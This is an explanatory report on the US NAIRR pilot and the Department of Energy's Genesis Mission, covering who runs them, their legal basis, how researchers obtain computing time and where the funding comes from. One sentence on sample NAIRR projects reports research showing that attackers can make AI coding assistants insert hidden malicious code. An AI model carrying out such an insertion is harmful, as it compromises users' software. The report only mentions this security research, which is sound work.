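# US national AI compute programmes: the NAIRR pilot and the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission

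## Who ordered the two programmes and who runs them

The United States government has two main programmes that give scientists computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a planned shared system that would provide computing power, data, AI models and training to American researchers and educators. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, has run a trial version, the NAIRR pilot, since January 2024. The Genesis Mission is a wider effort to speed up science with AI. President Donald Trump ordered it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE) is building it around its national laboratories. No law specifically establishes either programme, so both depend heavily on presidential orders and on who holds which post.

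### Compute, and why universities are short of it

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models. People usually measure it in chips or in hours of chip use. Training a large model can take thousands of specialised processors running for weeks, which few universities can afford.

Private spending has put the most advanced AI supercomputers out of their reach. Darío Gil, the DOE's Under Secretary for Science and the director of Genesis, told the department's staff in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025) that companies were building several AI supercomputers at tens of billions of dollars each. Each one therefore costs more than the NSF's entire annual budget, which is generally about $9 billion (Quinn, *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?*, 2026).

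The Energy Secretary can put computers the department already owns to a new use, while the head of the NSF has to pay or persuade others to provide them. The NSF, which Congress created in 1950 to support basic research, mostly makes grants, and it pays some universities to run supercomputers that researchers elsewhere can use. The DOE is responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile as well as energy policy, and it has 17 national laboratories, several of which house the government's largest supercomputers. The department's launch release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), puts its scientists, engineers and technical staff at roughly 40,000.

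### How the NAIRR got its authority, and lost some of it

Congress asked only for a plan for the NAIRR. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, told the NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to set up a Task Force to study whether a shared national resource was feasible and to draw up a roadmap. The Task Force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. Two of the academics, Michael Norman and Dan Stanzione, came from the supercomputing centres at UC San Diego and UT Austin. The same two universities are to run the NAIRR Operations Center, which was announced in September 2026.

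The Task Force published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It proposed that the NSF administer the programme through an office that would hold the budget and oversee the work, while a steering committee of federal agencies set the direction. An independent, non-governmental "operating entity" would handle daily operations with its own staff, and outside boards would advise it on science, technology and ethics. Other organisations, such as universities, laboratories and cloud companies, would own the machines. The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

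Congress did not take up the plan that year. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that gave the NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. The agency launched it on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline. The NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, listed 10 other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. The agencies included the DOE, the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The partners included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits such as EleutherAI. The NSF presented the pilot as a proof of concept that might attract funding for a full NAIRR. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years, but it has now run for nearly three.

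On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. The House Republican Policy Committee said the aim was to revoke or revise Biden-era provisions that burdened AI development and deployment. The pilot did not fit that description well, because it placed no requirements on AI developers.

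The revocation seems to have had less legal effect than one might expect, because an executive order directs an agency in using powers it already has. The NSF's power to fund research infrastructure comes from its own statutes, and it had met the 90-day deadline a year earlier, so it was able to continue the pilot and did. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan even recommended building a lean, lasting operation for the NAIRR. But since January 2025 the NSF has no longer been under instruction to run the pilot, which has depended on the willingness of the NSF to continue it and of the White House to allow it.

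The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, but that bill lapsed when the Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. On 25 June 2026 the committee voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House, after adopting technical changes from Obernolte and an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make the NAIRR's resources interoperable.

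The bill follows the Task Force's design closely. PolicySoup's summary, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), describes a steering subcommittee under OSTP, a programme management office at the NSF and a non-governmental operator chosen by competition. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), listed 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors, and as of early September 2026 it showed no action after the June committee vote. The House and the Senate would still need to pass the bill before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to start again. The unanimous committee vote is good evidence that few members object to the NAIRR, but weaker evidence that the bill will pass, because the 2024 version also had committee approval and got no further.

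### The NSF's missing director

The NSF has had no Senate-confirmed director for most of the time since Trump revoked Biden's order. During his first term, Trump appointed Sethuraman Panchanathan, a computer scientist from Arizona State University, as director. Panchanathan led the agency from 2020 and launched the pilot. He resigned in April 2025, more than a year before his six-year term was due to end, as the agency was starting to cancel large numbers of grants.

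Brian Stone, the agency's chief of staff, has run it since. Reporters tend to call him the acting director, but he signed a September memo to researchers, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), as the official "performing the duties of the director". Zhang (2026), in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*, reported from a staff memo that Stone would leave at the end of the year, and that the agency would work with the White House to find another acting director if the Senate had not confirmed Trump's nominee by 1 January.

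That nominee is Jim O'Neill, a former deputy health secretary who also served as acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Trump nominated him in February 2026. The Senate committee in charge cancelled a vote planned for 18 November after its Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, said he would not support O'Neill. Knott (2026), in *Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director*, expected the NSF to stay without a confirmed director "for the foreseeable future". The committee has not rejected O'Neill, but Republicans have little time to advance his nomination before Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January.

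In the spring of 2026 the administration also fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, the panel of outside scientists and engineers that governs the NSF, as a dismissed member told CBS News for *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. Rebecca Keiser, the acting chief of staff, was also due to leave by the end of November, with Rob Moller, the head of legislative and public affairs, taking over from her. *NSF Faces Another Leadership Shake-Up as Top Officials Prepare to Depart* (2026), from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), a lobbying group for researchers, argued that the White House had used this period to reshape the agency around its own priorities. COSSA has an interest here, because the NSF has stopped funding the agency's own social science directorate. But its argument fits Stone's September memo, which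 described the agency's new direction as consistent with the research priorities that OSTP and the White House budget office had set.

Below this level, the NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which pays for university supercomputers, manages the NAIRR. Katie Antypas, who came to the NSF from the DOE's computing centre at Berkeley, directed the office in August 2025, when the NSF invited bids to operate the NAIRR. The office's managers can keep a pilot running through a change of NSF director, but they are poorly placed to defend it in a budget dispute, which is usually a director's job.

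### The Genesis chain of command

Genesis has a clearer hierarchy than the NAIRR pilot, at least on paper. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Section 2 divides the work between two offices and allows for a third.

**The president's science adviser** provides "general leadership" by coordinating the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, an interagency science policy body, and issuing guidance to keep the work in line with national objectives. Michael Kratsios was the adviser at the launch and also the director of OSTP. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and later worked at the data company Scale AI.

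**The Energy Secretary** implements the mission within the DOE. The secretary sets priorities and must bring all the department's resources for Genesis into one secure system, the American Science and Security Platform ("the Platform"). The Platform joins supercomputers, cloud systems, datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. Chris Wright, who founded the oilfield services company Liberty Energy, was secretary when Trump signed the order.

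The secretary may designate a senior political appointee to run the Genesis Mission's daily operations. Wright chose Gil on the first day. The Department of Energy's programme page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), last updated on 18 September 2026, still lists Gil as director.

Section 5 divides the outside relationships along similar lines. The science adviser deals with the rest of the government. He convenes agencies, helps them align their AI programmes and data with the mission, and coordinates joint funding calls, prizes and fellowships. He also looks for chances to work with other countries. The Energy Secretary deals with companies and universities, which covers standard partnership agreements, rules on who owns inventions, and the vetting of outside users. The secretary must coordinate on partnerships with the science adviser and the White House's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

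The secretary and the science adviser share control of the research agenda. Under section 4, the secretary proposes at least 20 problems for Genesis to work on. The science adviser reviews them and leads other agencies in drafting a longer list, which became the National Science and Technology Challenges. The secretary reports to the president each year through the science adviser and the budget director.

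The science adviser has less power over Genesis than his title suggests. He can convene other agencies, but the order gives him no control of their budgets, and section 7 leaves their existing legal powers unchanged. Most of his tasks depend on the law permitting them or on Congress having provided the money. Wright's authority over the DOE's own machines and staff does not have these limits, so in practice Genesis is a DOE programme that other agencies may join.

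Gil's office supports research at all 17 DOE laboratories and is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. But the three main weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent part of the DOE with its own administrator, Brandon Williams. At the launch, Williams promised the agency's support.

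Gil's career helps explain his approach to Genesis. He came to the United States from Spain as a high school exchange student, took a doctorate at MIT and spent 22 years at IBM, becoming director of research. His official biography credits him as the force behind the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which in 2020 pooled computing time from government, companies and universities for research on the virus. Genesis also relies on partnerships, which Gil called "our only path to success" in his letter to staff. He contrasted it with the Manhattan Project, which the government ran alone and in secret, and argued that Genesis has to draw on private investment because companies now carry out two-thirds of the country's research and development.

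Gil also knows the NAIRR pilot well. Trump appointed him to the National Science Board during his first presidential term, and the board's members later elected him chairman, the first from industry in 30 years. In January 2024, while still at IBM, Gil said in the NSF announcement of the pilot that IBM endorsed the CREATE AI Act and called for full funding of the NAIRR.

### How firm each footing is

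Both programmes rest on general research powers that Congress gave the NSF and the DOE long ago. Genesis has the stronger backing for now because its presidential order is in force. The NAIRR has the better record in Congress, which asked for the original plan, and its bill has support from both parties.

A later president could revoke the Genesis order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. The pilot's survival suggests that Genesis could continue without the order, since the DOE would still own the supercomputers and could keep connecting them. The arrangements between agencies look more fragile, because the science adviser's role in Genesis and the common list of challenges both come from the order, and no statute would preserve them.

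Gil seems to share the worry. In a June 2026 interview for Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, he said that for his work to outlast political change, Congress would need to provide more money for research and pass a bipartisan law to codify Genesis. He said he was in "very active discussions" with members of both chambers.

A bill already exists, but it falls well short of what he described. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and its text (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the order "the force and effect of law". The American Institute of Physics's page on the bill, *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025), listed two co-sponsors in January 2026, both Republicans. By mid-July the bill was still in the House Science Committee,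 and PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act* (2025) recorded no activity on it. If the bill passed, a later president could not revoke the order alone. It would not meet Gil's other condition, because the order depends on Congress providing the money, and the bill would write that limit into law too.

### Where the programmes meet

The DOE was part of the NAIRR pilot from the start. It and the NIH jointly led NAIRR Secure, the branch for research on sensitive data. The DOE also supplied some of the first machines. Taylor (2024), in *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*, listed the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an AI testbed at Argonne National Laboratory among the initial resources, along with machines at university centres in Illinois, Texas and Pittsburgh.

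The connection in the other direction, from the NSF to Genesis, came later and is looser. Trump's order does not mention the NAIRR or the NSF. On 22 July 2026, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced that the NSF was joining OSTP, the DOE and other agencies in advancing the administration's AI priorities through Genesis. Stone offered the agency's experience in AI research, computing infrastructure, data, automated experiments and training. The announcement came with several initiatives, including a "Dear Colleague Letter", the NSF's usual way of telling researchers what kind of proposals it wants. The statement commits the NSF to take part but does not put the NAIRR under the DOE's control, and an agency head could withdraw the statement without asking Congress.

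Both programmes have also had to adopt a new official name for AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the administration's term. Federal documents now use it for AI of every kind, although "superintelligence" elsewhere generally means AI that far surpasses human ability. The NSF's *Super Intelligence* page therefore lists the NAIRR pilot under that heading and dates the agency's support for "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s.

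Bringing the two programmes closer together would probably have to start at the White House. Section 5 of the Genesis order already requires the science adviser to help agencies avoid duplicating one another's AI work, and it does not exempt the NAIRR.

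## How computing time and awards reach researchers

The NAIRR pilot gives researchers allocations of computing time or cloud credit, but they must fund salaries and all other expenses themselves. Under the Genesis Mission, the DOE pays teams to work on problems from an official list. It is also building a computing platform that Trump's order opens mainly to federal agencies and their partners.

### What the pilot has to give

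The NAIRR pilot, which owns no supercomputers, gives researchers time on machines that the NSF and the DOE already pay for, plus whatever companies and nonprofits contribute.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists what was available in January 2026. Five university centres had the newest government-funded machines, with a total of 1,360 NVIDIA H100 and Grace Hopper chips, including 608 at UT Austin and 456 at the University of Illinois. Researchers could also request older NVIDIA chips or experimental processors, such as those in Argonne's AI testbed. They share some of these machines with users of ACCESS, the NSF's general system for allocating supercomputer time.

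Companies offered cloud credits, software and access to AI models, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But NVIDIA, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud offers. Contributions are voluntary, so when a company pauses its offer, the pilot can do little except send researchers elsewhere.

Data is scarcer. Apon (2026), in *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*, counted ten "inaugural" NAIRR datasets after two years. Researchers had told the NSF early on that they lacked large datasets in their own fields and spent much of their effort cleaning the data they had.

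### Getting an allocation

A project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Researchers do not need US citizenship to use most of the machines. Universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply, and so can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to NSF's *All About The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Effort* (2024). Recipients have 12 months to use their computing time and must make their results openly available.

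Applicants can get resources from the NAIRR pilot in four ways. Most researchers file an ordinary research request, and teachers can ask for classroom resources. A start-up project gives a team up to three months on one machine to test its code. A "deep partnership" pairs a team with a company. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025) announced that Microsoft was offering up to $3.5 million in cloud credits this way for work on drugs, new materials and chip design.

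A research request is at most three pages long. About a page covers the scientific goal. Another lists the models and data the team will use, estimates how many chip-hours each step needs, and explains how the team arrived at those numbers. The rest describes the team and the technical support it wants. Dahan and colleagues told applicants to "show your math!" and warned them against grant-proposal language.

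In an example classroom request, 150 students each spend 10 hours a week for two weeks on a final project. They need a total of 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The Indiana University cloud system in the example deducts 32 units per GPU hour, so the instructor requests 96,000 units.

At least two reviewers read each research request, in roughly monthly rounds. They assess whether the method is feasible, whether the team has enough experience and is ready to start, and whether the project needs the pilot's resources. They also check whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, which cover most AI research.

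A committee with a member from every provider then matches the approved projects to machines. It can award less computing time than requested or offer a different machine. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that a good project too large for its chosen machine moves to one with more room, if capacity allows. Applicants who want only government machines can ask the committee to hide their proposals from the companies.

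Researchers get an answer within three months and then wait one to three weeks for access. That is slow in a field where models become outdated within months. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, listed among the first year's lessons that access might need to be faster and more interactive. The start-up track, new in January 2026, partly addresses this by giving a decision in two weeks.

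### What one team did with 200,000 hours

Allocations vary widely in size. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a UT Austin machine to train AI that models how proteins interact. Hubble, a project at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, received 200,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips through the company's DGX Cloud service. That was enough to run the team's 64 chips continuously for about 130 days.

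Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used the time to study memorisation, the tendency of language models to store pieces of their training text and repeat them. This matters when the text is a private address, a copyrighted book or the answers to a test. Memorisation is hard for outsiders to study in commercial models because they seldom know which texts a model was trained on or how often each appeared.

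The team therefore trained its own models in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions mixed in. The researchers randomly chose how often each item appeared, from not at all to 256 times, to measure how much repetition it took for a model to memorise something. The eight main models had either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

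The researchers found that memorisation depends on how often an item appears relative to the size of the whole training text. A model memorises a password better when it appears once in a small collection than when it appears once in a large one. In six more models, they varied when the items appeared and found that a model can forget sensitive text that appears only early in training. They advise developers to dilute sensitive material in a larger training set and to put it near the beginning. They released the models, data and code.

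This is a good result for the pilot because the experiment required training many models from scratch, which few university groups could pay for, and a company would have had little reason to publish all the parts. Even with a large allocation, Hubble's largest runs used only a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models, so the findings may not carry over exactly to commercial models.

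A similar team would have had more trouble in January 2026, when DGX Cloud was one of the paused offers. Purdue University's Anvil, one of the government-funded alternatives, had 64 A100s, and a project of this size would have needed all of them for four months. According to Antypas's slides, the largest computing awards involved industry and the DOE, which suggests that big projects suffer most when companies withdraw.

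### How many people the pilot reaches

In February 2024, the NSF projected that the NAIRR pilot would support 25 to 50 projects at launch and 100 to 300 once more resources arrived that spring. Bates, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, reported more than 150 awards by late 2024. The count reached 350 approved projects in April 2025 and more than 620 in January 2026, along with 61 classrooms. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* put the number of students at 6,000.

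In September 2026 the NSF reported more than 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes classrooms.

The work ranges widely. A group at UC San Diego is training a model to plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. A Cornell team built a simulator in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that they could do simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex.

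Demand is harder to measure than use. The best figures are from April 2025, when Antypas reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. Some of the other 250 or so requests were probably still under review, so the approval rate of the requests already decided was probably higher than 58% (350 of 600).

Project counts also omit the amount of computing time involved. In *One Year In*, OpenMined, a nonprofit partner that makes privacy software, put requests at 100 million GPU hours. The 1,360 newest government-funded chips could supply about 12 million hours a year if they were used for nothing else. The comparison is rough, since the pilot also has older chips and company clouds, but it suggests that researchers wanted several times what the public machines could supply. OpenMined concluded instead that computing was available and that data was the real obstacle. Its figure does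 not support this, because it measures how much computing time researchers requested rather than how much they received.

### The Operations Center, and whether this is still a pilot

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would set up and run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego centre, is the director of the Operations Center. The NSF is paying $35 million over five years.

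The money pays for organisation rather than chips. The Operations Center will coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that provide resources, run a single national website for requests, offer training and technical help, and set up a forum where users can report problems. The supercomputing staff at UT Austin will build the website on software they already use for their own systems. One of the centre's leaders, Maytal Dahan, also worked on the pilot's website, which should make the handover easier.

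More computing power has to come from elsewhere, most likely from the Leadership-Class Computing Facility at UT Austin. The NSF has said that the facility's Horizon machine will offer 100 times the AI capability of Frontera, the NSF's largest existing system. Bruch quoted Dan Stanzione, the head of the Texas centre, as saying that the facility would provide the computing and data infrastructure NAIRR users need, though Horizon will also have to serve other US researchers.

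Officials have not been consistent about the NAIRR pilot's status. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reported that the pilot had been set to expire in January 2026. In mid-January an NSF slide read "NAIRR Pilot Completed!", but a week later Dahan explained to researchers how to apply to it. The September announcement assigned the Operations Center to move "appropriate functions" of the pilot into a permanent system, without listing the functions or setting a date.

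The NAIRR is therefore best described as a pilot with a permanent operator. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) described the centre in November as still defining how a permanent resource would work. The NSF's current award for ACCESS, the wider system for sharing out university supercomputers, also ends in 2027, so that system is up for renewal while the centre makes these decisions.

### Regional hubs

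The NSF's other new programme, announced on 4 August 2026, provides $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are groups of universities working with state governments, companies and charities. The agency expects to make about 10 awards of $4 million to $12 million each, with at most one per state or region. The first proposals were due on 4 November.

NSF's hub awards pay for coordination, technical staff and training, and none of the money can be spent on computers. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (NSF, 2026) makes each group responsible for all its chips, storage, cloud services and software. Applicants must show that they have the computing or are acquiring it, and that it will be available for the full five years.

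This could draw in money that the NSF does not have. But it favours places that already have a willing legislature or a rich donor, and the universities with the least computing are often elsewhere. The rules offset this slightly, because each hub is asked to show how it will serve smaller institutions and community colleges.

### The Genesis Platform

Genesis starts with far more hardware. Section 3 of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) requires the Energy Secretary to set up a Platform with six components:

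- supercomputers and secure cloud systems, for training and running AI models and for simulations
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work
- computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software for improving designs
- foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, for each scientific field
- secure access to datasets, whether federal, company-owned, open or generated by DOE computers
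- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct

The Genesis Mission is meant to join federal data, AI models, supercomputers and robotic laboratories into a loop. In a search for a new battery material, for example, a model trained on federal data might propose candidates and a supercomputer might simulate them. A robotic laboratory would then make and test the best ones, and the results would be added to the data. The DOE's laboratories already had many of these components, but getting them to work together across 17 sites is new and probably the hardest part.

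Three of the department's existing machines are among the most powerful in the world. Aurora, at Argonne, has about 64,000 Intel GPUs. El Capitan, at Livermore, has about 44,000 AMD processors and is used mainly for nuclear weapons work. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has about 38,000 AMD GPUs.

The planned machines are larger and depend more on companies. In October 2025, a month before the order, the DOE announced two systems at Argonne with NVIDIA and Oracle: Equinox, with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice alone would have more than 70 times as many chips as the NAIRR pilot's newest machines combined, and each chip is more powerful. The department announced two more, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A DOE official told Reuters that under the AMD deal the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department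 would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. Researchers will therefore get only part of the machines' computing power.

The order names three groups of users. Federal agencies that take part in Genesis must use the Platform for work on the listed challenges. Students and researchers on new fellowships and internships are to get access while they work at the laboratories. Companies and universities can get access through partnership agreements, after vetting. They can contribute as members of the Genesis Mission Consortium.

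The order does not create an application process like the NAIRR's three-page request, which is open to any eligible researcher with a suitable project. Scientists can still apply for time on many DOE supercomputers through the laboratories' older programmes, so a university physicist may be able to use one of the Platform's computers without having access to the Platform itself. Dahan and colleagues pointed NAIRR applicants to the facilities at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge.

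### The order's deadlines

Trump's order gave the Energy Secretary six main deadlines, counted from 24 November 2025.

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from outside the DOE |
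| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president |

The clearest result of the Genesis Mission is the list of 26 challenges that the DOE published in February 2026, above the minimum of 20. They include building nuclear plants faster, developing fusion power and securing supplies of critical minerals. The energy secretary has to update the list every year.

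The other tasks are harder for outsiders to check, because the order does not require the secretary to publish the results. The 270-day deadline matters most to researchers, but it has the weakest wording. The secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" a working version of the Platform, and only if Congress has provided the money. A demonstration on one challenge would satisfy the order even if almost nobody could use the Platform.

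The annual report to the president would answer many of the open questions, because it must cover what the Platform can do, how far the laboratories share their computers, who is using the system and what scientific results it has produced. The first report was due on 24 November 2026.

### The Genesis awards

For most university researchers, Genesis has so far meant a chance to compete for funding. The DOE made the first Genesis awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025. Much of the money went into the Platform itself, including a shared cloud system for scientific data and models and a group of laboratories that builds the models.

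The open competition in 2026 drew about 5,000 proposals. Phase I awards fund the development of an idea, and Phase II awards are much larger. In July the DOE announced 278 projects, one of which will receive $60 million. In October it added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million. The DOE now counts 297 projects, seven more than the two rounds combined, so its total probably includes a few awards made outside them.

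If all 290 awards came from the 2026 call, about one proposal in 17 succeeded. NAIRR applicants have succeeded much more often, but they asked for less. A Genesis award can pay for scientists, students and equipment, which a team must already have to make use of a NAIRR allocation.

### Who chooses the question

The deeper difference is that NAIRR applicants choose their own research questions, while Genesis applicants have to show that their work advances one of the government's challenges. NAIRR reviewers mostly assess whether a project is feasible and needs the computing resources. *Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) drew the same contrast between the NAIRR and FASST, an earlier DOE plan for AI that was to focus on the department's own scientific and security problems.

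The NAIRR spreads a modest supply of chips over about 900 teams, so it can rarely give any of them enough for industrial-scale work. Genesis can put $60 million into a single project, but its results depend on whether officials picked the right problems. Hubble would have fit poorly under Genesis, because the order's six priority fields, which range from manufacturing to semiconductors, do not include the study of AI itself.

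The NAIRR and Genesis may become less distinct. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR Operations Center, has described the centre as specifically aligned with Genesis because it gives the wider research community a route to computing and data. So far this has not changed the NAIRR's published review criteria, which do not mention the Genesis challenges. If the centre adds them, researchers working on other questions will have fewer places to apply.

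## Where the money comes from

Since July 2026, the White House and technology companies have announced more than $7 billion for the Genesis Mission. But Congress has not yet decided how much the DOE can spend on it in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. The NAIRR gets much less than the Genesis Mission, and roughly $400 million a year less than its planners thought it needed.

### Four kinds of figure

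Announcements about the two programmes mix four kinds of money:

- An appropriation is money that Congress has put into law for an agency to spend.
- A budget request is what the president asks Congress to provide. Committee bills and drafts belong here too, because no agency can spend from them until they become law.
- An announced commitment is an agency's promise to spend money on something, usually out of appropriations it already has or hopes to get.
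- An in-kind contribution consists of goods or services, such as cloud credits or access to AI models. The company that gives it generally also decides what it is worth.

Adding these amounts together can count the same money twice. For example, the $293 million the DOE commits to Genesis research teams comes mostly from appropriations Congress had already made.

### The NAIRR's funding gap

The Task Force's planning estimate, which most resembles a budget request, was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Of this, $2.25 billion was for computers, data and other resources, with a new round of investment every two years. The operating entity would need another $55 million to $65 million a year.

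The sums that followed were much smaller. Biden's budget request for fiscal 2025 included $30 million for the pilot, but Congress funded that year through a continuing resolution, which generally repeats the previous year's amounts. At the launch, companies contributed in kind. NVIDIA valued its computing and software at $30 million over two years, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. The NSF has announced a commitment of $35 million for the Operations Center, which comes to $7 million a year.

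Even if the pilot had received the full $30 million in a single year, plus $25 million from the two companies, it would have been about $378 million short of the Task Force's figure. If only the Operations Center award is counted, the gap is $426 million. Both figures somewhat overstate the shortfall, because the pilot also uses supercomputers paid for by other NSF and DOE budgets. Comparing operations funding alone is fairer, and on that basis the new centre will get roughly an eighth of what the Task Force recommended.

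The NSF is poorly placed to close the gap. The newsletter *Appropriations Update* reported that a House bill for fiscal 2027 would give the agency $7 billion, 20% less than in fiscal 2026. The Senate may well want more, but even money that Congress appropriates may not reach researchers. According to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), the New York Times found that over the past year the NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget.

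### What is in the $5 billion

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (22 July 2026) gives the largest figure for Genesis. It describes the money as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies but does not break down the total by agency or year.

Some of the funding can be traced through the agencies' own announcements, collected in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026). The DOE figure below is the size of its 2026 funding call, as reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). All six figures are announced commitments.

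| Agency | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | AI for science, including biosecurity |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | The same |
| NSF | $380 million | Not specified | 20 automated laboratory sites |
| NSF | Over $80 million | Not specified | Data infrastructure |
| NSF | Up to $100 million | Not specified | Datasets ready for AI |
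| DOE | $293 million | 2026 call | Research teams |

These come to about $2.4 billion, slightly less than half of the $5 billion total. The rest presumably comes from DOE spending outside the call and from other agencies, such as the health department and NASA. The White House release describes what many of these agencies will contribute but gives no dollar amounts. Their contributions include existing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so if the $5 billion includes the value of those datasets and facilities, part of it is not new spending.

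The Defense Department's $1.3 billion was the largest item, and it was for a fiscal year that had not started. FedScoop reported that the department was "on track to commit" its contributions, so the money was not yet secured. About a quarter of the $5 billion therefore depended on a budget that Congress had not yet passed.

The NSF's three items add up to as much as $560 million, or 16 times its award for the NAIRR Operations Center. The agency has put much more of its AI infrastructure money into laboratories and data for Genesis than into running the NAIRR.

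Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the day of the announcement, the White House's senior science adviser also said overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Spending more on Genesis while the total shrinks would leave less for other federal research.

### What the companies have pledged

Also on 22 July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner support through the Genesis Mission Consortium. Google announced $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for language models.

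In October, 11 companies pledged a total of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) lists $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, and AMP and Emerald AI $100 million each. Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron each pledged $50 million.

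Company support totalled $2.5 billion by late November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The July and October announcements add up to $3.2 billion, so the October pledges probably included much of what companies had already promised. On these figures, company support roughly tripled in four months.

These contributions are in kind, and they are worth less to the programme than the same amount in cash. A laboratory can spend cloud credits only on the provider's own products, not on salaries, and the credits probably cost the provider less than their stated value. NVIDIA's $1 billion covers five years, an average of $200 million a year.

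Companies have commercial reasons to take part. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, said that companies were investing now and "then the revenue will flow" (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). Scientists who build their work around one company's models or chips may keep paying for them after the free credits run out.

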